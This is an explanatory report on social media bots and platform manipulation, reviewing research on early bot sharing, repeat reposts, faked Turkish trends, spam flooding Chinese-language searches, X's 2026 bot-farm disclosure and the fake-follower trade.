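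Sharing of low-credibility links was similarly concentrated on Bluesky, a smaller network that opened to the public in 2024. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) reports that ten accounts, 1.8% of those that shared any such link, posted 62% of them. These accounts posted almost nothing else and may have used automation. A few busy accounts could dominate because low-credibility material was rare on Bluesky, making up 0.08% of all posts according to *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025).

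### The first seconds

Shao and colleagues examined the 1,000 most widely shared low-credibility articles and 60,000 accounts that had helped to spread them. They measured the time of each share from the article's first appearance on Twitter, so that they could group shares of different articles by how soon they came. They divided the first hour into intervals, very short at the start and longer towards the end, and compared the bot scores of the accounts that shared articles in each. Likely bots were most common in the first few seconds.

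Shao and colleagues conjecture that this early activity puts the article in front of many users and so makes it more likely to go viral. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose that a single share of an article has an 80% chance of leading nowhere. If ten accounts with separate audiences share it, the chance that all ten shares lead nowhere is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

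The article's chance of catching on has risen from 20% to 89%, assuming that real people follow each of the ten accounts. A bot followed only by other bots would not raise that chance.

By the arithmetic alone, ten shares would help just as much an hour later. Early shares could matter more if trending lists or ranking software reward rapid growth, or if the first human readers are impressed by an article that already has dozens of shares. According to Li and Gao, the model that ranked posts on Twitter in 2023 used several thousand pieces of data, including past engagement. An early burst of shares might therefore have raised a post's predicted appeal to later viewers. It is unclear whether this was also true in 2016.

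Bots may also share articles early simply because software can post a link the moment an article appears, while a person needs time to notice it. Some websites use automated accounts to announce everything they publish, and these accounts would be among the first to share an article whether or not anyone had planned to make it go viral.

The study also looked at timing only for articles that succeeded. If bots gave the same early push to thousands of unsuccessful articles, the push can't explain why the others succeeded. There is weak evidence of this in the earlier version of the study, where likely bots made a larger share of the posts about less popular articles, but that figure covers all posts, not just those in the first few seconds. A proper test would compare the early minutes of successful and unsuccessful articles. An experiment that randomly chose which articles received an early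 push would be even better.

Twitter's data make even a good comparison difficult. Suppose that Ana posts an article, a bot reposts it, and Ben sees the bot's repost and reposts it too. Twitter's data record only that Ben reposted Ana, so the bot seems to have had no effect on him. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to reconstruct exactly how a post travelled. The record of early bots' influence is lost, and researchers have to estimate the path.

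*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) is the closest later test. It tests whether cascades, each made up of an original post and its reposts, grew larger or travelled further from the original post when they had a higher proportion of coordinated accounts. Coordinated accounts affected essentially only the initial engagement, while the later and deeper stages depended on ordinary users acting on their own. This supports a modest version of the conjecture, in which early helpers can bring a post its first audience but cannot make that audience pass it on. However, some of the coordinated accounts may belong to people rather than bots.

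### Naming someone with many followers

To study the mention tactic, Shao and colleagues looked at posts that linked to one of the 1,000 most viral articles and also mentioned or replied to another user. They left out mentions in the form "via @name", which usually credit a source. They then sorted the accounts into three groups by bot score and compared how many followers the mentioned users had. All three groups tended to mention popular people, but the accounts with the highest bot scores mentioned users with the most followers.

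On 14 November 2016, the conspiracy website Infowars published an article claiming that "illegal aliens" had cast three million votes in the presidential election. One account linked to the article in 19 posts, each of which mentioned Donald Trump. Twitter later suspended the account. The article was shared more than 18,000 times.

Shao and colleagues suggest that operators want popular users to think an article is circulating widely, and hope they will share it with their own followers. The tactic could spread an article even if it failed nearly every time. If a user with 10 million followers reposted only one in every 100,000 such posts, each attempt would still bring the article to an average of 100 followers. The study shows whom the accounts mentioned, but it does not report how often those users reposted the article, so it does not establish whether the tactic worked. The 18,000 shares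 of the Infowars article do not show whether the 19 posts helped spread it either.

It is also possible that nobody chose targets for their reach. An account that posts only about national politics will naturally mention famous politicians, whether a person or a program runs it. If such accounts also tend to have higher bot scores, the same pattern would appear even if nobody planned to recruit popular users.

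Shao and colleagues also looked for geographic targeting but did not find it. Bot operators can list any location in a profile, so an operator trying to influence the election might have chosen closely contested states. In the three months before the vote, likely bots that named a US state in their profiles published 793,909 posts with low-credibility links. Accounts naming Montana, Maine and Wisconsin published more of these posts than expected, based on Twitter users in general. Across all the states, however, likely bots were no more active where the race was close. If anything, they were slightly more active where one candidate had a comfortable lead.

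### Whether people pass on what bots share

Both tactics depend on real people reposting bots' posts. Shao and colleagues found that likely humans did most of the reposting of low-credibility articles, and that they reposted likely bots almost as much as they reposted one another. The result held when they changed the threshold for classifying accounts as likely human from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6. They concluded that people, as a group, do not distinguish between low-credibility content posted by bots and by humans.

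The data do not quite support that conclusion, because they contain reposts but not views. If people saw far more posts from bots than from humans, similar numbers of reposts would mean that they ignored most of what the bots posted. If they saw fewer, they would have been especially receptive to bots. Lisa-Maria Neudert of the Oxford Internet Institute noted in the Science Media Center collection that Twitter made some posts less visible, but the data it gave researchers did not show which ones, so some heavily boosted posts may have reached few people. Botometer's errors would also make bots and humans look more alike, since some of the reposted accounts it labeled as bots were probably people.

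Shao and colleagues cite a second pattern as evidence that bots prompt a disproportionate amount of human sharing. A low-credibility article with twice as many posts from likely bots as another typically had more than twice as many from likely humans. For fact-checks, the two numbers rose in proportion.

The same numbers can mean that bots matter less as an article becomes more popular. Suppose one article has 10 posts from bots and 50 from people, and another has 20 from bots and 150 from people. The 10 extra bot posts may have led people to post 100 more times, or the second article may have been more exciting, so both bots and people shared it more. The final counts don't show which happened.

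### Deleting accounts from the network

Researchers can also estimate how much bots matter by deleting them from the data and seeing what remains. Shao and colleagues built a network from reposts made before election day, linking two accounts if one had reposted the other. They deleted the network's 227,363 accounts one at a time, along with every repost each had made or received, and tracked how many articles and reposts were left. They did this in three orders, starting with the accounts that had been reposted most, those with the highest bot scores, or those that had reposted others most.

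Deleting the most reposted accounts first shrank the network fastest, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots. Deleting the accounts with the highest bot scores first was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles, and it also worked well for reducing reposts once about 10% of the accounts were gone. Shao and colleagues concluded that removing the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots could "virtually" eliminate the spread of low-credibility links.

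Ten per cent of this network is about 23,000 accounts. Only 6% of accounts in the random sample had scored above 0.5, so if the network was similar, deleting 10% would have removed roughly 9,000 accounts that Botometer classified as human. The exercise also assumes that nobody else would have posted the same articles after the deletions.

*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on data from 2020 and got a very different result. Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote the 2018 study, also worked on this one. In a 10% sample of all public posts, the team found 2,397,388 that linked to low-credibility sources. They ranked 47,012 accounts by their behaviour in January and February, then deleted them in that order from a network of reposts made between March and October. A ranking could therefore do well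 only if it predicted who would spread low-credibility content later.

Ranking accounts by bot score was the least effective of the four methods tested for choosing which accounts to delete. Deleting more than 2,000 accounts in this order left most of the low-credibility content in place, but deleting the ten accounts that had attracted the most reposts in the first two months removed 34.3% of it. The most influential spreaders included political commentators, low-credibility news outlets and the official accounts of both major US parties.

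Part of the difference comes from what each team deleted. Shao and colleagues removed an account's own posts, everyone's reposts of them, and the account's reposts of other people's posts. DeVerna and colleagues left that last group in place, so a bot that only reposted others would have no effect on their 2020 result, however much it helped spread those posts. They conclude that bots rarely originate low-credibility content but may still boost it. Their study leaves the early-sharing conjecture open, but gives little support to the idea that deleting bots would remove most of the problem.

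### Why false news spreads faster

Eight months before Shao and colleagues published their study, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral concluded in *The spread of true and false news online* that people, not bots, made false news spread faster than true news. They examined about 126,000 cascades, from 2006 to 2017, of stories that fact-checkers had investigated. False stories reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true ones. They were also 70% more likely to be reposted, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them, such as age and number of followers.

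To find out whether bots caused the gap, Vosoughi and colleagues used Botometer to identify bots, then ran the analysis with and without them. Bots had sped up true and false stories by roughly the same amount, so the gap remained either way. It also remained when the team deleted every cascade that a bot had started, including people's reposts, and when they used a different bot detector. They suggest that people prefer to share what is new to them. The false stories in their data differed more from what users had recently seen on Twitter and drew more replies expressing surprise.

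The two studies are about different questions. Suppose that without bots, true stories would reach 1,000 people and false ones 6,000, and that bots increase both by half, to 1,500 and 9,000. Another 3,000 people see false news because of bots, but false stories still reach six times as many people as true ones. So bots could do considerable harm without being the reason false stories reach more people than true ones.

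Shao and colleagues say their findings complement those of Vosoughi and colleagues, and point to two differences in method. Vosoughi and colleagues studied only stories that fact-checkers had picked, which are a small part of what low-credibility sites publish. Shao and colleagues also object that the earlier analysis overlooked bots that repost links originally shared by people.

The objection about fact-checked stories has some merit, but Vosoughi and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They asked three students to check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and found nearly the same gap between true and false stories. The objection about reposts is stronger. Removing a bot removes its own reposts, and deleting the cascades that bots started removes people's reposts of those bots. Neither step clearly removes a repost by someone who found a human's post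 only because a bot had reposted it. Even so, such reposts would explain the gap only if bots prompted more of them for false stories than for true ones.

On the Chinese platform Weibo, bots do not seem to have favoured false stories. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, compared 11,393 posts that Weibo's moderators or the police had judged to be misinformation with 16,416 posts of real information. They identified bots with software trained on accounts that human reviewers had labelled. On average, bots made up 29.3% of the accounts that reposted misinformation and 31.1% of those that reposted real information. For comments, the figures were 10.9% and 14.7%.

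However, nearly half of the real posts came from Weibo's trending topics, which may attract more bots than ordinary news does. The software was also wrong about 15% of the time in tests. Wan and colleagues did not compare how soon bots joined in, so bots could still have promoted false stories earlier than real ones.

On Twitter, some later evidence points the other way, but only slightly. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* reports that the median of the daily average bot scores was 0.25 for accounts behind vaccine posts with low-credibility links and 0.22 for accounts behind vaccine posts overall. The difference was statistically significant, but too small to suggest that bots were the main accounts sharing those links.

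Ranking software could also give false stories an advantage, even without bots. Li and Gao simulated Twitter's 2023 ranking system to see what would reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts. Changing how much each kind of reaction counted made little difference or made things worse, but holding back a post until the system predicted enough replies or quotes helped. The 2023 system cannot explain the gap that Vosoughi and colleagues found, because their data end in 2017. In newer data, though, a false story may spread faster because people prefer it, because bots push it or because the software shows it to more people, and we cannot tell which from repost counts alone.

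## Mass reposts, repeated reposts and flooded searches

A few quick bots are enough to share an article in its first seconds, but other tactics need a large volume of posts. An operator can have bots repost one message many times so that more people see it, or have hundreds of accounts post the same phrase at once so that it appears to be trending. Bots can also fill search results with junk, which keeps people from finding the news they are looking for.

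The simplest way to get many reposts is to use many accounts. Twitter disclosed a China-linked network in 2020 with 23,750 core accounts and roughly 150,000 others that amplified their posts, according to Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest*. An operator with fewer accounts can have each one repost the same thing repeatedly.

### Undo, then repost

X lets users undo a repost and then repost the same post. Each new repost can put the post back into their followers' timelines. Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) call this repeat reposting in *Attentional DoS*. "DoS" stands for denial of service, an attack that overloads a server with requests. Here, the reposts use up people's attention.

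Toya and colleagues analysed about 4.43 billion reposts from April 2025 to March 2026. The reposts came from cascades that drew at least 1,000 reactions and began with a post that X's software had classified as Japanese. Someone might repost the same post twice by accident, so the researchers called an account a repeater only if it did so at least three times.

Repeated reposts occurred in only 0.20% of all user-post pairs. Even so, 357,044 accounts reposted at least one post repeatedly, and 895,086 posts had at least one such repeater. Most of the activity came from 8,685 accounts, or 2.43% of the repeaters, which each repeatedly reposted 100 or more posts and together accounted for 88% of all repeater-post pairs.

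A post is not suspicious just because many accounts reposted it more than once. The post with the most such accounts, 18,874, was a convenience-store chain's giveaway that people could enter every day by reposting.

### Whether repeating brings new readers

Toya and colleagues could not see how many people viewed a post, so they counted the different accounts that reacted to it. They matched each post that someone had repeatedly reposted in the first few hours with a post that had no repeats but had grown in the same way up to then. Both posts in a pair started in the same month, at the same hour of the day, and either both on a weekday or both on a weekend. They then compared how many accounts had reacted to each post after seven days.

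They also estimated the reach of the account that had reposted each post most often. Follower counts were not available, so they looked at other posts that the account had reposted only once in the previous 30 days. They took the median number of new accounts that reacted in the six hours after each of those reposts, then divided the repeaters into thirds by reach.

The results are differences between natural logarithms. For low-reach repeaters and a three-hour window, the difference was −0.89. Since

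$$e^{-0.89} \approx 0.41,$$

the repeated posts ended up at about 41% of the size of their matches. The table converts the other results in the same way, so 100% would mean no difference.

| Reach of the main repeater | Repeats in the first hour | Repeats in the first 3 hours | Repeats in the first 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Middle | 111% | 73% | 68% |
| High | 130% | 96% | 79% |

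Later growth increased with the repeating account's reach but not with the number of repeats. In the three-hour comparison, doubling the account's reach was associated with a final size about 13% larger relative to the match, and doubling the number of repeats with a final size about 12% smaller.

Accounts with small audiences repeatedly reposting things that aren't catching on is a more likely explanation than repetition driving readers away. To reduce this problem, Toya and colleagues also compared repeated posts with posts that a habitual repeater of similar reach had reposted only once. The overall difference nearly disappeared. Repeated posts were about 2% larger with a three-hour window and about 6% smaller with a six-hour window. The extra reposts apparently reached the same followers again.

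Posts did better when the repeaters had high reach or when several of them repeated the same post. Because the study is observational, neither comparison can show whether the repeats helped or the accounts chose posts that were already growing. Suitable matches existed for at most 7.2% of the posts with early repeats, so the table covers only an unusual minority. The researchers chose their questions and methods while looking at the data, and they present the findings as hypotheses for others to test.

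A log of repost events grows each time someone undoes a repost and makes it again, even if no new person has reacted. Counting distinct accounts therefore measures popularity better than counting events.

### Mostly advertising

To find organised repeating, Toya and colleagues looked for posts where at least three of the repeaters, and at least half of them overall, were habitual. Only 9.5% of the posts with repeaters qualified, but they received 83.3% of the repeat reposts.

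Among the organised repeats for which the researchers could retrieve the text, 98.2% promoted posts in Chinese, identified by Chinese characters with none of the kana that Japanese also uses. Only 0.4% promoted posts containing political or election vocabulary. About 11% promoted posts with links to adult content, and 9% promoted posts promising extreme financial returns. The remaining four fifths matched none of the team's word lists, which leaned towards Japanese, but the researchers read a sample and judged it to be the same sort of commercial spam. They have not yet checked this by systematically labelling a random sample. They also don't know how Chinese posts got into data that X had labelled Japanese, so the figures don't measure how common such spam is in Chinese-language posts generally.

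Many of these accounts repeated a post about once every 24 hours, so a detector that looks only for accounts acting within the same minute would miss them. In April 2025, accounts acting within a minute of one another dominated 19.2% of the newly targeted posts, but from October the share was below 5%. The same operators may have slowed down, since 84% of the accounts that acted in these bursts were also among those repeating posts daily. However, the team did not follow individual accounts over time.

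Political posts were repeated quite differently. Of 151,409 repeated posts with political vocabulary, 81% had a single repeater, typically an account that reposted a message of support, an attack or a call to vote three to nine times. A coordination network cannot detect an account that acts alone. Such an account may also belong to a sincere supporter, which the data cannot confirm or rule out.

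Toya and colleagues suggest that X could give less weight to a user's second repost of the same post, or limit how quickly users can repeat a repost. To detect groups in which each account does only a little of this, X would have to look for accounts that habitually repeat reposts and keep choosing the same posts as one another.

### Trends made from deleted posts

Undoing an action can also help to fake a trend. Twitter refreshed its list of trending phrases every five minutes, based on what users had recently posted. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found that the software did not check whether those posts had been deleted.

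Operators in Turkey had exploited this since 2015. A large group of accounts posted the chosen phrase at almost the same time, each adding a few random words from a Turkish dictionary. One post read, in translation, "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts usually deleted the posts within ten minutes, but the phrase still trended. In 71% of the cases with precise timing data, the operators had deleted all their posts before the phrase reached the trending list.

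Deletion helped them because people who clicked on the trend found no nonsense posts to report, and the customer's own posts could appear first on an almost empty page. It also hid the activity from the owners of hijacked accounts, many of whom were still using Twitter normally. The researchers interviewed 13 people whose accounts appeared to be hijacked. Some did not know, while others knew but felt helpless or did not think it mattered much.

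To see the operation from inside, Elmas and colleagues created an account and signed it up for a free-follower scheme they suspected of stealing passwords. Over the next six months, 563 posts they had not written appeared on the account and were quickly deleted.

These trends were easy to detect with a record of the deletions. The team used a public archive of 1% of all Twitter posts, which also logged when users deleted them. They counted a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted posts of random words about it, equivalent to about 400 on the whole of Twitter, and users had deleted more than 45% of all random-word posts about it. In a test on 851 trends, this rule flagged no genuine ones and missed about 1% of the fakes. It works because ordinary users rarely post strings of random words and delete them minutes later. A bot classifier could hardly do as well, because people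 and bots share many habits. The rule would not recognise a trend faked in another way.

Elmas and colleagues found that 108,682 accounts promoted 19,485 phrases this way between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, fake trends filled an average of 47% of the top five trending spots in Turkey each day and about 20% of the top ten worldwide. They usually reached the trending list about five minutes after the posts appeared, while other trends took a median of 63 minutes.

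About a third of the phrases that trended in 2019 were advertisements, mostly for betting sites. Others were appeals to the government for jobs or pardons, and 12% were political. One group of accounts promoted 80 phrases supporting the ruling party and 80 supporting its main rival, so its operator was probably selling trends to any buyer.

### When real people join in

On 3 September 2018, bots made a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" trend in Turkey. Thousands of people then saw a hateful slogan that seemed popular, and many posted to object to it. At least five academic studies later attributed the hashtag to the Turkish public, because the posts that had made it trend were gone by the time anyone collected data.

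Other fake trends drew little response. When bots promoted a hashtag for a café in Samsun, nobody else seems to have used it. Toya and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schlessinger and colleagues, which estimated that trending only modestly increases the number of posts using a hashtag. An operator can therefore get a hashtag onto the trending list fairly reliably, but can't count on starting a public argument about it.

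### Purges and replacements

Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019, and Twitter acknowledged the attacks. They reported it again in June 2020, and Twitter promised to pass the report to the right team. Three years later, in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, Elmas (2023) found that operators were still exploiting the flaw and that the list of accounts had grown to 212,916.

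Twitter had removed or disabled these accounts in batches of thousands at least six times since June 2018. After each purge, operators quickly replaced the accounts, often with ones that they or a supplier had kept in reserve. Of the accounts that still existed in February 2023, 65% had first joined an attack more than a year after they were created. Purges helped for a while. Fake trends made up 30% of Turkey's top five trends for most of 2021, fell to 10% by March 2022 after a large purge, and climbed back to 20% by November.

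The accounts were also hard to recognise from their profiles. About 9% of those that survived had no visible posts, and most had apparently stopped posting at least a month before their last attack. A classifier that examines an account's visible posts would have little or no evidence to use. Twitter does not seem to have targeted the accounts involved in the most attacks, since roughly 40% had gone both among those Elmas had seen in one attack and among those seen in more than twenty.

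In February 2023, about 200 bots posted the same hashtag within one minute, accusing Elon Musk of ruining Twitter. The hashtag reached first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

Removing accounts doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Twitter could have done that by no longer counting deleted posts, or by moving a phrase down the list for each deletion, as Elmas and colleagues recommended. They believe Reddit already resists this kind of attack because it ranks posts by their current votes, so bots that withdraw their votes also lose the benefit.

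### More posts than the limit allows

Deleting posts also apparently let accounts exceed Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day, which included reposts. An account that posted every six seconds would reach the limit in four hours. If it deleted all its posts each time it reached the limit, it could publish 14,400 in a day, leaving aside Twitter's limits for shorter periods.

Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, looked for accounts that did this. They used a paid data service that notified outside companies of deleted posts so that they would erase their copies. Over 30 days in April and May 2021, they collected records of about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts. To calculate how many posts an account had published in a day, they added the number it had deleted to the change in its total. For example, an account whose total fell by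 1,000 while it deleted 5,000 posts must have published 4,000 new ones.

They identified 1,715 accounts that exceeded the limit on at least one day. Only 120 did so more than once, and some of those published over 26,000 posts in a day. The one-day cases are less certain because Twitter sometimes supplied outdated totals, which made accounts look busier than they were. A few accounts may also have had permission to exceed the limit, as Amazon's customer-service account apparently did. By September 2021, Twitter had suspended 13 of the 1,715.

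The same records showed groups of accounts that repeatedly liked and unliked the same post. Because a person can tap the button by mistake, Torres-Lugo and colleagues kept only accounts that had unliked the same post at least five times. From these, they kept only clusters of ten or more connected accounts. Typically, several accounts liked and unliked the posts of one central account, which later deleted those posts. One post in these clusters promised people over 100 followers within half an hour if they completed some tasks.

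Repeated likes might make ranking software treat a post as newly popular, but Torres-Lugo and colleagues did not test this. By September 2021, Twitter had suspended 20% of the 1,884 accounts involved, a far higher share than among accounts that broke the posting limit.

It is unclear whether X has closed these gaps. Elmas last reported seeing fake trends on 7 April 2023, a month before Turkey's election, and the evidence on likes and posting limits dates from 2021. Undoing and repeating a repost still worked in March 2026, when Toya and colleagues stopped collecting data.

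### How spam buries the news

A flood of spam can hide a story without persuading anyone. The posts don't need likes, and the accounts don't need followers, as long as the posts appear in the search results. Whether a flood works depends on how many genuine posts it has to outnumber. If people publish 50 posts an hour about a city, 950 spam posts an hour will make up 95% of the results. If a major event raises the number of genuine posts to 5,000 an hour, the same 950 will make up only 16%.

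On 24 November 2022, an apartment fire killed several people in Urumqi, in western China, where residents had been under strict COVID-19 controls. Protests spread to other cities, and people who searched Twitter for those cities' Chinese names found escort advertisements, pornography and gibberish. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* describes an analysis in which suspected spam accounts at one point posted more than 95% of the latest results for "Beijing".

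Fung reported at the time, in *Twitter searches for China protests bombarded by spam and porn*, that some researchers suspected the Chinese government or its allies of drowning out the protests. Mengyu Dong, a researcher at Stanford, said such advertisements had existed for years but had become far more frequent that weekend, often coming from accounts that had been dormant for years.

Michigan Public (2022) reported that some of the bots might simply have been advertising sex services, which are illegal in China. A journalist from the news site Semafor contacted one of the advertised accounts and was asked where in Beijing the customer was.

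Counting the spam afterwards can also make a steady amount look like a surge. Twitter removed spam accounts continuously, so a search made in late November would find most of that week's spam but little from earlier in the month. Stanford FSI's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, which examines the November flood, is named after this kind of error.

The spam continued in quieter times. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found more than 1,000 spam accounts in search results in mid-May 2024 and suggested that the real number was many times higher. Searches for places outside China, including Australia, brought up gambling advertisements, partly because bots used the names of places with popular sports teams. The links led to Chinese gambling sites that appeared to be operating. Searches for Chinese cities brought up advertisements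 for sexual services.

The organised repeat reposts that Toya and colleagues found in 2025 and 2026 also mostly promoted Chinese commercial spam. Together, these findings make it likely that advertisers produce much of the spam that buries Chinese-language news. They do not rule out that a government adds to it, or pays spammers to post more, when protests begin.

Researchers could look for that by recording the search results continuously. If advertisers kept posting at their usual rate, spam would make up a smaller share of the results during protests, because more people would be posting about the city. A larger share would mean that someone had increased the spam. It would not show who, since advertisers might also post more when a city's name is attracting searches.

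### X blames Beijing

On 30 January 2026, a user complained that spam had made Chinese-language search on X nearly unusable. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, replied that the Chinese government floods search results with pornography "whenever there is political unrest" to keep its citizens from finding real-time information, according to NTD's *China Floods Elon Musk’s X With Porn During Unrest to Bury Dissent*. Bier also said that China had 5 to 10 million accounts registered before X tightened its sign-up rules.

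This is the most direct statement from inside the company, which has login data that outsiders lack. But the posts quoted in the press do not explain how X linked the accounts to the government, or how it distinguished a state operation from an advertising business. The estimated range is also very wide. *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users*, published in an Australian policy institute's The Strategist, objected to the "remarkable casualness" of such a serious accusation.

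### 200,000 accounts, 200 of them on data centres

X made a more formal disclosure on 27 August 2026, saying its safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm, a set of about 200,000 accounts under common control. According to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". They claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the power grid.

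X did not name the accounts or the operator, and did not say in its statement what the other 199,800 accounts, 99.9% of the farm, had been doing. They could have been used to flood searches or sell likes, or not used at all. X also did not say how many people had seen the posts about data centres.

The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) presents the campaign as having an effect, but X had written only that the posts "could" manipulate the debate.

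Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then looked for the posts, as Stan (2026) recounts in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*. Linvill noticed an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, in X's screenshots and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers." Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 had received no engagement.

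The evidence supports a slightly weaker statement, because a post without likes or replies may still have had a few readers, and a search for one hashtag would miss accounts that never used it. Still, the posts Linvill found are very unlikely to have changed American opinion. By early September, X's own announcement had 3.2 million views.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) provides separate evidence that a campaign existed. It had already described a group of users who used ChatGPT to make comments and images about electricity costs. A set of probably inauthentic accounts then posted them on X, some with the same hashtag. According to OpenAI, the group appeared to support the Chinese government's priorities. The posts often linked to genuine news stories. They misled readers about who was speaking, but repeated worries about electricity bills that many Americans already had.

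DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, welcomed the exposure of the network but criticised X for sharing so little data about it compared with what Twitter used to release about removed networks. DiResta worked on such data at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of removed networks and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The researchers could check what the accounts had done, whether the evidence supported the platform's claim about who ran them, and whether anyone had noticed them. Login records might show that a network operated from China, for example, without showing that the government directed it.

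DiResta argues that a large number of accounts is evidence of effort, not of impact. As an example, DiResta cites data that Twitter released in October 2022, the day before Musk took over, on six networks that had targeted that year's US midterm elections. Three were linked to China and three to Iran. The networks had published 705,864 posts, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes. The most successful post drew 31,303 reactions. Outsiders could calculate these figures because they had the posts, but X has not provided the posts for the 200,000 accounts it announced in 2026.

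## Fake followers and the market that sells them

The networks whose posts nobody liked had many accounts but no audience. Some sellers offer the appearance of an audience. They have provided fake followers for around a cent each to raise the follower count on a customer's profile.

### What a buyer gets

Fake followers help a buyer only if other people, or software, treat the follower count as a measure of importance, because the fake accounts don't read posts, buy products or vote. Influencers, who earn money by recommending products to their followers, have the most direct reason to buy, because their fees depend partly on that count. Other buyers want to look established to clients. *Fame for sale* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2015) cites a press report that American banks had begun to look at loan applicants' Twitter and Facebook accounts, where a popular profile might help. The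 paper adds that spammers can use bought followers to make their advertisements seem more trustworthy.

A high count may also attract real followers, and buyers clearly expect it to.

### Where the followers come from

The simplest fake followers are accounts that a program has registered in bulk. One account can follow hundreds of people, so a seller can use it for many customers. Some sellers copy the names and photographs of real users to make these accounts look less empty.

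Hijacked accounts are more convincing because they have a real history. Elmas and colleagues joined a free-follower scheme in Turkey whose operators used such accounts to fake trends. The same access would let the operators make the accounts follow paying customers.

Other services arrange for real users to trade follows. A member follows strangers in exchange for followers or a small payment. Real people run these accounts, so a bot classifier is unlikely to flag them. Follow-back rings work the same way, except that members follow one another without needing a seller.

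Sellers also deal in old accounts. The buyer changes the account's name and photograph but keeps its creation date and sometimes its followers. An account from 2012 looks more trustworthy than one from last week, both to readers and to any software that treats age as a sign that an account is genuine.

Bought followers often disappear. Platforms suspend the accounts, owners of hijacked accounts regain control and unfollow the customers, and people who traded follows may unfollow once they have what they wanted. If a seller has used one account to follow 50 customers, suspending that account lowers each customer's follower count by one.

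### 3,000 followers for $46

Researchers studying fake followers needed accounts they knew were fake, so in April 2013 Cresci and colleagues ordered 1,000 Twitter followers from each of three sellers, for $19, $14 and $13. Two sellers delivered more than the team had paid for, 1,169 and 1,337. Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts almost immediately, before the team could collect their data, which left 3,351 accounts from the three sellers combined.

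For comparison, the team assembled 1,950 accounts of real people. Of these, 469 belonged to volunteers who had followed the project's Twitter account and solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The other 1,481 belonged to Italians who had posted about their country's 2013 election, and two sociologists had checked these accounts by hand.

At the time, newspapers were reporting what share of a politician's followers were fake, often relying on rules of thumb from bloggers and marketing firms. Cresci and colleagues tested several of these, including a list of 22 rules that its author had applied to followers of Barack Obama, Mitt Romney and Italian politicians. An account earned human points for things such as having a name, a picture, at least 30 followers or at least 50 posts, using punctuation, or posting from an iPhone. It earned bot points for failing most of these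 tests.

The list correctly classified 1,936 of the 1,950 people as human, but it did the same for 2,889 of the 3,351 fake followers, or 86%. It classified only 185 of the fake followers as bots and left 277 undecided. Most of the fake accounts had a name, a picture and some punctuation, so they scored enough human points to pass.

Another rule was to suspect accounts that posted through outside programs instead of Twitter's own website. It classified only 12% of the accounts correctly, far worse than chance. The fake followers had nearly always posted from the website, while the real people had used other software, such as phone apps.

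The team randomly selected 1,950 of the fake followers for the machine-learning tests, to match the number of people. The averages below, calculated from the team's totals, show where the two groups differed.

| Average per account | Fake followers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts it followed | 451 | 466 |
| Accounts that followed it | 18 | 916 |
| Posts collected | 61 | 1,350 |

The fake accounts followed about as many others as real people did, so a rule against following too many accounts would have caught few of them. But they had few followers of their own. The most informative measure the team tested was the share of an account's follows that were mutual, because a seller can make an account follow anybody, but strangers rarely follow it back.

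Checking for mutual follows requires two long lists for every account, which were slow to collect under Twitter's limits on data requests. Cresci and colleagues therefore also built a classifier from data that were faster to collect. It still labelled more than 95% of the original accounts correctly.

That figure comes from a collection in which half the accounts were fake and all the fakes came from three sellers. On a list where fakes were rare, a smaller share of the accounts the classifier flagged would be fake, as with any bot classifier. The real people in the collection were also unusually active, having volunteered for a study or posted about an election. Someone who opens an account only to read may have no posts and five followers, and can look much like a fake.

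### Devumi

In January 2018, the New York Times published *The Follower Factory*, an investigation of Devumi, an American company that sold followers, reposts and views. Confessore, Dance and colleagues (2018) estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied customers with more than 200 million Twitter followers, which means it had sold each account about 57 times on average.

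The reporters set up a test account and paid $225 for 25,000 followers, or 0.9 cents each. Roughly the first 10,000 looked like real people, with full names, photographs and home towns, according to *US company sells over 200 million twitter followers*, The Irish Times' reprint of the investigation. Most of the other 15,000 had no picture and had jumbled letters and numbers for names.

At least 55,000 of Devumi's accounts copied the personal details of real Twitter users, including minors, with small changes to the username such as an extra letter or underscore. One account with the name, photograph and biography of a Minnesota teenager promoted pornography. Devumi had used it to serve customers for almost two years before Twitter's software flagged it.

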